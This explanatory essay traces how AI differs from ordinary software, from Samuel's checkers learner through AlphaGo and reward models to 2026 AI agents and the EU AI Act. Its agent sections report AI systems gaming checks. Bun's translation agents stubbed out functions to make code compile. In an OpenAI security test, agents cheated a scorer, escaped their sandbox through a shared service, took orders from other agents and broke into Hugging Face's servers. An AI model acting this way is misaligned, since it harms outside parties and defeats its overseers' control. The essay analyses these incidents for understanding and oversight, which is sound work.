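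Samuel trained the program by having it play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after each move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. After Alpha had lost three games, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get Alpha out of what was probably a dead end.

In the first series of 28 games, at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point, and two of them lost that position and later regained it with the opposite sign. The program played extremely poorly at first, but by the end people were calling it a better-than-average player. It still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner, an elementary ending.

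Samuel wrote that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of playing time to play better than the person who programmed it. Other accounts give 10 to 20 hours. His own figures are consistent with both, since 28 games averaging 68 moves, at up to 30 seconds a move, would take up to about 16 hours. His evidence was self-play results and the opinions of amateur opponents, rather than a scored match against himself. Outplaying Samuel was also a modest standard. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, published eight years later, described a greatly improved version that still could not outplay masters.

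Samuel therefore wrote part of the procedure and training produced the rest, which makes the program an AI system, though one that was very easy to interpret. It used 16 trained numbers at a time, compared with the 10,000 in the coffee machine's camera. Each of the 16 was attached to a feature Samuel had defined, and he could print them out at any time.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

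The argument about such machines is more than a century older than Samuel's program. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She added her own commentary, *Notes by the Translator*. In the note that *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints in full, she warned against exaggerating the engine's powers. She thought it could not originate anything and wrote, "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." But she expected it to influence science indirectly. In a passage that Libarynth's *the analytical engine* quotes, she argued that putting mathematics into a form the engine could handle would throw new light on the mathematics.

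Whether her sentence holds for Samuel's program depends on what counts as the order. He knew how to order a machine to adjust 16 weights by a fixed rule, and it did so, but he did not know how to order it to play better checkers than he did, because he did not know the right weights.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied to Lovelace that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He expected critics to say that the surprise was his own doing and that the machine deserved no credit for it. He answered that people tend to assume, wrongly, that knowing a fact means immediately knowing everything that follows from it.

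This is a good reply to the claim that machines cannot surprise us, but it only addresses whether we can predict what a machine will do. Samuel's program would have surprised people even with its learning switched off. His timings imply that it could examine roughly 3,000 positions in 30 seconds. A person who spent a minute on each position would need about 50 hours to predict a single move, even if they knew every weight. The Therac-25 also surprised everyone, although people had written its entire procedure.

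Turing's second reply was to propose machines that learn. Instead of programming an adult mind, he suggested building a simpler one, more like a child's, and teaching it. The teacher would often have very little idea of what was going on inside. This reply does bear on who wrote the procedure, provided that the teaching isn't an indirect way of writing it. In a passage quoted by *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), Turing said that arranging a machine's experiences so that they built it up into "a previously intended form" would be a gross form of cheating, almost as bad as hiding a man inside.

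This reflects fairly well on Samuel. He refused to give the program standard openings or other human knowledge of how to play, and he had no set of weights in mind to steer it towards. But he supplied the list of features and admitted he had found no satisfactory way for the program to generate its own.

In 2001, Bringsjord and colleagues tried to turn Lovelace's objection into a test, as *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) recounts. A machine passes if it produces something by a repeatable process and its designer cannot explain how. Samuel's program would fail because he could recompute any move from the weights, even though he could not have predicted the weights themselves. The test measures whether a designer can explain a result afterwards, not whether the designer wrote the procedure or foresaw the result.

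*Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) finds Lovelace's objection repeated in current criticism of AI as a research assistant. It answers, in the spirit of Turing, that we should ask whether the system produces novel, informative and useful insights. That is a sensible question to ask about an assistant, but it doesn't settle where the insights came from.

### Wiener's warning

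Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. He rejected the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it.

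Samuel's program was Wiener's main example of a machine doing so. After 10 to 20 hours of play, he wrote, such programs were clearly better than the people who had programmed them, so their makers no longer had completely effective control over them. He conceded that the programs could take only a rigid set of factors into account, but people who had played against them found originality in their tactics, and Wiener found it even in the weights.

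He then argued that machines may act too fast for people to correct them. He granted that people can eventually understand any machine they build, but they may do so only after it has finished acting, just as a driver who reacts too slowly may understand what is happening only after the car has hit a wall.

Wiener also worried about the purposes people give machines. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, he may go bankrupt over unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned to fight by playing war games might sacrifice the country to win on points if the rules for victory left out what the country wanted. Wiener compared such cases to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. He concluded that if we cannot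 interfere with a machine once it has started, we need to be sure we have given it the purpose we really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

The checkers program supports the first of these arguments much better than the second. It took about half a minute per move, and Samuel could step in at any time and restore earlier weights. The bottle factory isn't an example of excessive speed either, because its owner has six months to act and lacks only the information. Speed also has little to do with learning. The Therac-25 did not learn, yet its beam struck before anyone could stop it. Wiener's worry about speed fits AI agents better, since they often act with nobody watching, but in 1960 he had no real machine to cite as an example.

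### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives extracts in which he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's, specified in advance, or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer specified. He said that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

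This is an odd claim for Samuel to make, because a year earlier he had stressed that his program received a list of features whose correct signs and relative weights were "unknown and unspecified". If nobody knew the weights, nobody can have put them in. He could answer that he put in the rules of checkers and the rule for adjusting weights, and that everything else followed from those. But if "put in" covers whatever follows from what people put in, it applies to any machine, including Thompson's circuit, and we can't learn from it whether anybody wrote the procedure or could have foreseen it. As a claim about the procedure, Samuel's reply either contradicts his own paper or is too weak to count against Wiener.

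It is much better as a claim about the objective, and his paper contains the evidence. Samuel himself fixed the sign, plus or minus, of the term for being ahead in pieces. He noted that if he had reversed it, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which each side tries to lose its pieces, and would have kept getting better at that game with training. The program could learn that mobility mattered less than it had seemed, but learning could not change which of the two games it was getting better at. Mobility and control of the centre fit his description of subsidiary intentions rather well, because they mattered only as far as they helped with the aim he had set.

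Wiener and Samuel both thought that machines pursue the purposes people give them. In Wiener's examples, the bottle factory does what its owner ordered, and the monkey's paw delivers the £200. Samuel concluded from this that there was no reason to fear the machine, while Wiener concluded that careless instructions were frightening. Samuel's choice between magic and an illusory will also misses Wiener's point, because a machine can arrive at weights that nobody chose without having a will.

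Samuel held to his view for the rest of his career. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In a draft epilogue to his checkers papers, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he described the program's improvement as "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign that the method had much merit. Even players below master level could find its weaknesses and lead it into positions it played very badly. In comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) wrote that people who shared Wiener's outlook did science and civilization a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings".

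That last remark is about who should answer for the result. It is fair in the case of the bottle factory, whose owner gave a foolish order. It is less convincing when the order is sound and the harm comes from the procedure that training produced, as when the camera mistakes a hand for a cup. A person may still be at fault in such a case, perhaps for testing too little, but that has to be investigated, because it doesn't follow from the fact that a person set the objective.

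### Move 37

A Go match in Seoul in March 2016 put both men's claims to a public test. AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On its 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals hardly ever play so early. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to respond. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one.

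Like Samuel's program, it combined a look-ahead search with a learned judgement of positions. DeepMind first trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could often predict the next move. The network then improved by playing against versions of itself. A second network learned to estimate the chance of winning from a given position, and the search used both. DeepMind supplied some hand-made inputs, such as the number of empty points next to a group of stones, but training set the millions of numbers that determined how to combine them, and those numbers had no labels like "mobility".

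David Silver, who led the project, told the magazine *Wired* that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000. This estimate is better evidence than the commentators' astonishment. It came from the network that had learned from human games, so AlphaGo did not get the move by imitating its examples. AlphaGo chose the move because its search and its own estimates of winning favoured it. The people at DeepMind were much weaker players than Lee and had not known how to order AlphaGo to play the move, so Wiener was right about the procedure.

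One win doesn't prove that move 37 decided the game, and some of AlphaGo's surprises were bad. In the fourth game, Lee played a 78th move that AlphaGo had also considered very unlikely. AlphaGo responded with a mistake that nobody had programmed into it, and went on to lose. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, reported that the mistake came at move 79, but that the program's estimate of its chances didn't fall until around move 87.

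Samuel's reply still holds for AlphaGo's objective. DeepMind specified that a win under the ordinary rules of Go counted as success, and nothing in the match suggests that AlphaGo was pursuing anything else. It would even give up points when it was ahead, because a win by half a point counted as much as a win by twenty. Strong players read intentions into move 37, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari has since used AlphaGo to argue that AI is an agent. Any intentions behind the move were subsidiary to winning, as Samuel said.

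### An objective learned from ratings

Checkers and Go have rules that say who has won. Nobody can write such a rule for a helpful answer or a tactful letter, so developers of language models often train the objective as well. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second system, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a number r that predicts these choices. A common formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

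P = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A gets 2 and B gets 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with a high r.

Samuel had fixed the sign of his piece term by hand and could say exactly what it rewarded. With a reward model, the goal towards which the language model's procedure is adjusted is itself a trained system. The developers choose the raters, their instructions and the formula, and the raters supply the judgements. But none of them specified r, and they have to run it to find out what it rewards in a new case, so the part of Samuel's reply about intentions "specified in advance" no longer fits.

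The part about derived intentions holds up better. A reward model is derived from people's judgements by a rule that people wrote, so one can still say that the objective has a human source. But in checkers, one can test a subsidiary aim, such as valuing the centre, against the main aim by checking whether programs that have it win more games. There is no written aim to test r against. Developers can collect more ratings, but raters can be wrong.

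Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind encountered this problem when they demonstrated the method in 2017. They trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using people's judgments of video clips of its attempts. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters had rewarded the appearance of a grasp, which is very close to what Wiener meant by a colourful imitation of a purpose.

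Samuel had already noticed a small version of the problem in his own program. It adjusted its weights to make two scores agree, and it computed both scores from those same weights. In a footnote to the 1959 paper, he pointed out that the program could have done this by measuring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. The scores would then have agreed perfectly but had nothing to do with good play. The piece term prevented this, because Samuel had decided himself what it should reward. Developers of language models also add fixed terms, such as a penalty when the model drifts too far from its starting version, but nobody has been able to write down a fixed term that measures whether an answer is good.

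## Two jobs handed to AI agents in 2026

Samuel's program and AlphaGo could only choose legal moves, however well they learned to play. An AI agent can edit files, run programs and use websites, so it has far more actions to choose from, and they take effect outside any game. In May 2026, agents translated a large program into another programming language in 11 days. In July, agents taking a security test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. In both cases, people set the task and left the agents to work out how to do it.

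### How an agent works

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers put it inside a conventional program, which they call a harness. The harness runs a loop:

1. It gives the model the task, a list of the available tools (such as a web browser or a command line) and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model continues this text, usually by reasoning about what to do next and then naming an action.
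3. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the record.
4. The model reads the longer record and chooses again, until it declares the task finished or runs out of time or budget.

People write the harness and usually the task, but the model chooses the action at each step. An agent that chose from 20 actions at each of 50 steps would have about 10^65 possible sequences, and most agents have far more than 20 options because they can type any command.

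In a travel example from Raji and Bashir's *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a chatbot can suggest an itinerary, while an agent can also book it and make sure it doesn't clash with other appointments. According to a framework they quote, which Singapore published in January 2026, there is no agreed definition of an agent, but agents usually plan and act with some independence, over several steps, to achieve "a user-defined goal".

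### Autonomy and agency

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels of autonomy, each named after the role it leaves to the user. Its example is a request for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request |
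| 2 | Collaborator | They share out the work. The user can edit anything the agent produces or take over its part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, and asks for the user's views. The user can request changes but can't take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, or before actions that need the user's consent |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can read its log and switch it off |

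The same model with the same tools can work at any of these levels, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision rather than an automatic result of greater ability.

They distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out an intention, using "intention" loosely enough to include machines. In their examples, an agent's agency depends on its tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency, as a landmine does. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Developers can therefore restrain an agent by involving a person more often or by giving it fewer tools.

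Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of level 5 outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they accept that it may be reasonable in a closed environment, where the agent cannot affect the outside world. Some researchers would not build level 5 agents at all. Feng and colleagues also propose that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent operates. A change in the agent's tools or environment could invalidate the certificate, because the agent might then behave differently.

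### Translating Bun

Bun is a program that runs and tests software written in JavaScript, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year, in the programming language Zig. By 2026 Bun had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, and the same kinds of bug kept appearing. Programmers using Zig have to release memory themselves. If they forget, the program gradually uses up the computer's memory, and if they release the same memory twice, the program may crash. Rust is another language, and its compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects many of these mistakes.

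*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents rewrote Bun in Rust between May 3 and May 14, using an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Sumner ran about 50 workflows, which gave agents small tasks, such as translating one file or fixing one error. One agent did each task, at least two others looked for reasons the result was wrong, and another made the corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at a time, and the whole job would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Sumner thought three engineers would have needed about a year, during which they could do nothing else, so he would never have done the rewrite that way.

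| Stage | What Sumner specified | What the agents settled | How he and the agents checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Translate everything at once and keep the program's structure and behaviour | When each piece of data should release its memory | Agents reviewed the proposals, and Sumner read them |
| Translation | Try three files first, then all 1,448, following a written guide | The Rust code itself | Two reviewing agents compared each file with the original |
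| Compiling | Split the program into about 100 parts that don't depend on each other in circles | Where to move tangled code, and how to fix about 16,000 errors | The compiler and two reviewing agents |
| Testing | Make every existing test pass | The cause of each failure and its repair | Bun's own tests, on three operating systems |

Sumner and Claude worked out the translation guide in a three-hour conversation, so it is hard to say exactly where his specification ended. After that, he spent most of the 11 days reading what the agents produced. When something went wrong, he usually changed the instructions rather than the code. On Feng and colleagues' scale, his role was closest to consultant, although he also made the final decision to accept the result.

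The agents sometimes followed Sumner's words without doing what he wanted. When he asked them to get all the parts to compile, they replaced functions that contained errors with empty stand-ins. Empty functions compile, but a program full of them does nothing. The agents also began to write long comments justifying their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to explain, and both problems stopped within a few hours.

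A change of wording was not enough for some of Bun's tests, which deliberately use up a computer's resources. He wrote that running them required "stronger isolation than 'please'". He had the operating system limit how much memory and processing power they could use, but the machine still crashed several times.

Sumner could check the result unusually well because Bun's tests were in a language that did not depend on Zig or Rust, so the agents could run them unchanged. On Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Two days after the first complete run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. An agent can make a test pass by skipping it, so once everything passed, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running. He reports that the agents did not skip or delete any.

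The tests still missed 19 known cases where something that used to work had stopped working. One came from a line that both performed an action and checked the result. Zig runs such a line in every version of a program, but Rust leaves this kind of check out of the version it builds for users, so the action was left out too. The fault did not appear in the developers' version. In another case, the translated code used 64 as a temporary stand-in for 2,048, with a comment saying so. Bun could therefore store only 270,272 file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects reached the limit.

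No person had written these lines, but the agents had produced ordinary program text, so the Bun team could find the faulty line and correct it, as AECL's engineers had done with the Therac-25. People can inspect the new Bun's code as readily as the old code, though nobody can similarly read how the model arrived at it.

Sumner isn't a neutral judge. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the story is good publicity for its model. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, confirmed one part of the story by looking inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He found an unreleased version of Bun with the names of 563 Rust files. This is good evidence that Anthropic relies on the translation in a product people use, but little evidence of the translation's quality. Most of the evidence on quality comes from Sumner's own measurements.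 In one, after 2,000 repetitions of a task, the old Bun was using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609. About 4 per cent of the Rust code is still in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler's protection is weaker.

### The test that reached Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a "flag", a string of data that serves as proof. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. In July 2026, it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous work so that it could measure its models' full ability.

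OpenAI relied on isolated virtual computers with no internet access for protection, and it intended the agents to work separately. This was in effect level 5 in a closed environment, which Feng and colleagues thought might be acceptable. But the agents all got the software packages they needed from one shared service inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents used this service to exchange messages and, through previously unknown flaws, to reach the internet.

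Between July 11 and July 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19, and the next day it connected that activity with the attack.

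OpenAI then invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour, two from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5 per cent to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a short summary of the findings.

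### Why the agents did it

Some of the ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the weakness the agent had to use could not be exploited. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. Within about four hours of setting up the board, they could work out the flag for any task without breaking into anything. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so they could have just submitted it. But some agents had read the published ExploitGym paper, which describes a further check on whether the agent used the intended weakness. They wrongly assumed that OpenAI applied this check too, and spent days trying to make their cheating look like a proper solution.

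Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The reason agents gave most often for joining was to find out how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for passwords and computing resources for the group. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, as did early press reports. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's data, and quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The accounts are compatible, since agents had searched for answers before the main attack began. For the attack itself, I would give more weight to the outside researchers, because they examined the reasons agents gave for joining.

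OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. In a training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this. The simulated robot hand had similarly learned that appearing to grasp was enough. OpenAI also found that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. It thinks they began to use message boards because it had trained some of them to work together on shared tasks, and they continued to do so in situations where it had not permitted this.

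Once they could communicate, agents also adopted goals from each other. One agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Another agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agent runs at random and found that nine had received work from this agent, either directly or through other agents. Feng and colleagues allow for one agent to be another's user, but OpenAI had not set that up here.

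Some agents even ended their own attempts early so that the others could learn how the scorer responded. This fits Samuel's account of derived intentions only loosely, because the decision to stop early can be traced to the task OpenAI set only through other agents' requests, and it made the agent less likely to complete its own task.

Much of the evidence on the agents' motives is reasoning that they wrote down as they worked, and Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59 is a reason not to take such text at face value. The agents' reasoning is better evidence than that account, because they wrote it before they acted and it fits their messages and actions. The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they could study and could remove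 confidential material from their report, although they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

### What counts as doing the task

Sumner's agents and OpenAI's both found ways to meet the stated test without doing the work it was meant to check. An empty function satisfies an instruction to make a program compile, and a flag worked out by other means satisfies a scorer that checks only flags.

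Sumner caught the problem because he was reading the output and knew what he wanted. He could also settle most disputes about correct behaviour by checking the Zig version, which already did what the Rust version was supposed to do, so every task had a solution. The agents' route to a working translation was therefore useful to him even though he hadn't chosen it. He did not at first expect the experiment to work, and he did not foresee the 19 faults, but he could recognise a good result.

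ExploitGym involved three different standards. Its designers wanted agents to exploit a particular weakness. OpenAI's scorer checked for the flag. The agents tried to satisfy a stricter scorer, which they had read about but OpenAI was not using. Their attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores. OpenAI had not asked for the attack, but the wording of the task did not determine which of the three standards the agents would work towards.

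METR had run into a related difficulty in June 2026, when it estimated the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR published three figures because the estimate depended on whether cheating counted as success.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at two-hour tasks. It completes 40 properly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 40.

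| Treatment of the 20 cheated attempts | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 60 out of 100, or 60 per cent | More than two hours |
| Count them as failures | 40 out of 100, or 40 per cent | Less than two hours |
| Leave them out | 40 out of 80, or 50 per cent | Two hours |

The model did the same things in each row. Someone has to decide what counts as completing a task, and the instruction given to the model may not include a definition.

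### Were the settings to blame?

One can reply that a series of bad choices by people at OpenAI is enough to explain all of this. They switched off safeguards, gave agents impossible tasks and connected them all to one shared service. They also had warnings. On May 8, during training, an agent without internet access received a spreadsheet task that required files available only online, and it tried to break through the shared service to reach them. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, staff traced an alert to the same kind of activity in an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5, after agents overloaded it, but resumed the tests two days later.

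Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises these missed signals, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI's later experiments also support the reply. When it ran the model with the instructions and harness it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold in some cases. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack. The company made these estimates itself, after it knew what to look for.

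I find this reply convincing about responsibility, though legal liability is a separate question. By July, OpenAI had good reason to expect that its agents would try to get out, even if it could not have said where they would go. A soldier who lays a landmine is in much the same position. OpenAI has said that the incident should never have happened.

The reply does not fully explain what the agents did. If OpenAI had given the same 198 tasks and the same access to a conventional program that tries a fixed list of attacks, the program would have worked through its list and reported 198 failures. It would not have read a paper about the scorer or looked for clues at another company. The settings also did not determine what every agent did. Some agents that found the message board refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly infrastructure hacking". The settings explain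 why the attack was possible and why nobody stopped it sooner, but the agents chose Hugging Face as a target.

The incident also suggests that limiting an agent's tools may not restrain it. OpenAI had withheld internet access from the agents, and they got it anyway. If an outside body had certified them for work in a closed environment, the certificate would have stopped applying on July 8 without anyone at OpenAI noticing.

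CyberScoop reported in August that OpenAI had concluded that alignment, meaning getting a model to pursue what its developers intend, had failed as much as security. The changes OpenAI announced address both. For security, it is isolating its test computers more strictly from each other and from the internet. It now requires automatic monitoring of the agents' written reasoning in all training and testing that gives tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. It also wrote clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can restart it.

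On the alignment side, OpenAI is changing its training to reward models for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also training them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to issue them. OpenAI paused some training while it made these changes, and at the end of August its largest planned run was still on hold.

Engineers can check that a network connection is closed, although unknown flaws may remain, as OpenAI discovered. They can't check in the same way that a retrained model will stop when it is given an impossible task. As with the coffee machine's retrained camera, they can only test it again, in this case by giving it more impossible tasks and counting how often it stops.

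## Where European Union law separates AI from ordinary software

Most of the rules in the European Union's AI Act apply only to an "AI system", so the Act needs a line between AI and ordinary software. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024. Its definition of an AI system is one long sentence in Article 3(1). In the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the Union's executive divides that sentence into seven elements. An AI system:

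1. is based on a machine;
2. is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy";
3. "may exhibit adaptiveness" once it is in use;
4. has objectives, which can be "explicit or implicit";
5. "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs";
6. produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions;
7. can affect a physical or virtual environment through them.

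Most of the wording comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries. Its 2019 definition described a machine that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". In 2023 the OECD replaced "human-defined" with "explicit or implicit" and added that the system infers how to generate its outputs. The new wording also fits a language model trained with a reward model, whose objective people influenced but did not write down. The Union copied this version closely. The main difference is that the Act includes autonomy and adaptiveness in the definition, while the OECD mentions them in a separate sentence as things that vary between AI systems.

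Almost any computer is a machine whose outputs affect something, so the arguments are about autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives and inference.

### Autonomy and adaptiveness

Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The European Commission concludes that a system passes this test unless it works solely under full manual control. A system that produces a recommendation by itself passes even if a person typed in the data.

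On this reading, the office coffee machine probably passes too, since it pours and stops by itself after someone presses a button. One sentence in the guidelines sets a stricter test, requiring an output that no human has "explicitly and exactly specified". The coffee machine would fail that test because the designer's sheet of twelve situations specifies every output. But the guidelines then return to the broad test, under which any reasonable degree of independence is enough. Lawyers at Linklaters objected in Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"* that most computer programs, including their word processor, run by themselves once somebody has written them.

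The Commission also writes that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", because a system's ability to infer makes it autonomous. That is true of an AI agent, but a thermostat or a landmine acts on its own without inferring anything, so autonomy does little to distinguish AI from other machines.

Adaptiveness, which means that a system goes on learning while people use it, is even less useful for distinguishing AI from ordinary software, because the word "may" makes it optional. Without that word, the definition would exclude most language models, whose internal numbers stay fixed after release.

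### Objectives and purposes

The guidelines distinguish a system's objectives from its intended purpose. Objectives are internal. A developer can write them into the system, for example as a score to maximise, or they can be implicit, in which case people have to work them out from the system's behaviour or its training data. The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. (A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.)

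When the coffee machine's manufacturer trains a camera to detect cups, the camera's objective is to match the labels on the training pictures. The machine's intended purpose is to serve drinks in an office without scalding anyone. The camera that learned to detect shadows met its objective but served the intended purpose badly once someone moved the lamp.

The law gives more weight to a system's purpose, which plays an important part in deciding whether the system is high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). A provider therefore has to state what a system is for, even if nobody can state exactly what its training rewarded. Providers also have to consider uses they did not intend. The definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026),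 the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. The agents that gave each other assignments during OpenAI's security test illustrate why this matters.

### What it means to infer

The Act's phrase is "infers how to", and the European Commission reads it as referring to the period when people build the system. Recital 12 mentions the ability to "derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". Claude 3.5 Haiku derived its way of adding from training text. In ordinary usage, a calculator could be said to infer 95 from 36 and 59, but its designer supplied the carrying rule.

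The recital then says that the definition should not cover systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Natural persons are human beings, as opposed to companies. This closely matches the distinction between a conventional device and a trained one. The word "solely" matters because people write large parts of every trained system. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, similarly says that a system that infers creates outputs without being bound only by rules that humans defined.

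Recital 12 names two families of techniques that allow a system to infer. One is machine learning, and the Commission describes several kinds. A spam filter learns from emails that people have labelled. A drug company's system may group chemical compounds without any labels. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, so the text itself supplies the labels. A robot arm can learn to grasp by trial and error.

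The other family consists of "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", and the best-known example is the expert system. To build one for medical diagnosis, programmers interview doctors and write down the doctors' knowledge as rules. One rule might be that fever and a stiff neck suggest meningitis, and another that suspected meningitis calls for a test of the spinal fluid. A part of the program called an inference engine applies the rules to the facts about a patient, adds any conclusions to those facts, and repeats this until no rule applies. For a patient with fever and a stiff neck, it recommends the test, although no single rule links those symptoms to it.

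### What the Commission leaves out

From paragraph 40 onwards, the guidelines describe four kinds of system that may fall outside the definition.

| Kind of system | Example | Reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Aids to mathematical optimisation | A trained model that speeds up part of a weather simulation | It improves the speed of a calculation, and does not go beyond "basic data processing" |
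| Basic data processing | A database search for everyone who bought a product last month | It follows fixed rules that people programmed, with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that looks ahead and scores positions by a formula | It applies rules laid down in advance and needs no learning from data |
| Simple prediction | A forecast that tomorrow's temperature will be last week's average | A basic statistical rule performs just as well |

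The two middle rows follow recital 12 closely, but the other two rest on different grounds. The Commission accepts that simple predictors may technically use machine learning, but excludes them because of their performance. It classifies logistic regression under optimisation, and this classification has caused most of the problems.

A bank can use logistic regression to estimate whether a borrower will fail to repay. Suppose it considers only missed payments in the past year and annual income in thousands of euros, and training on old loans produces this formula:

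total = −2 + 1.5 × missed payments − 0.05 × income

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

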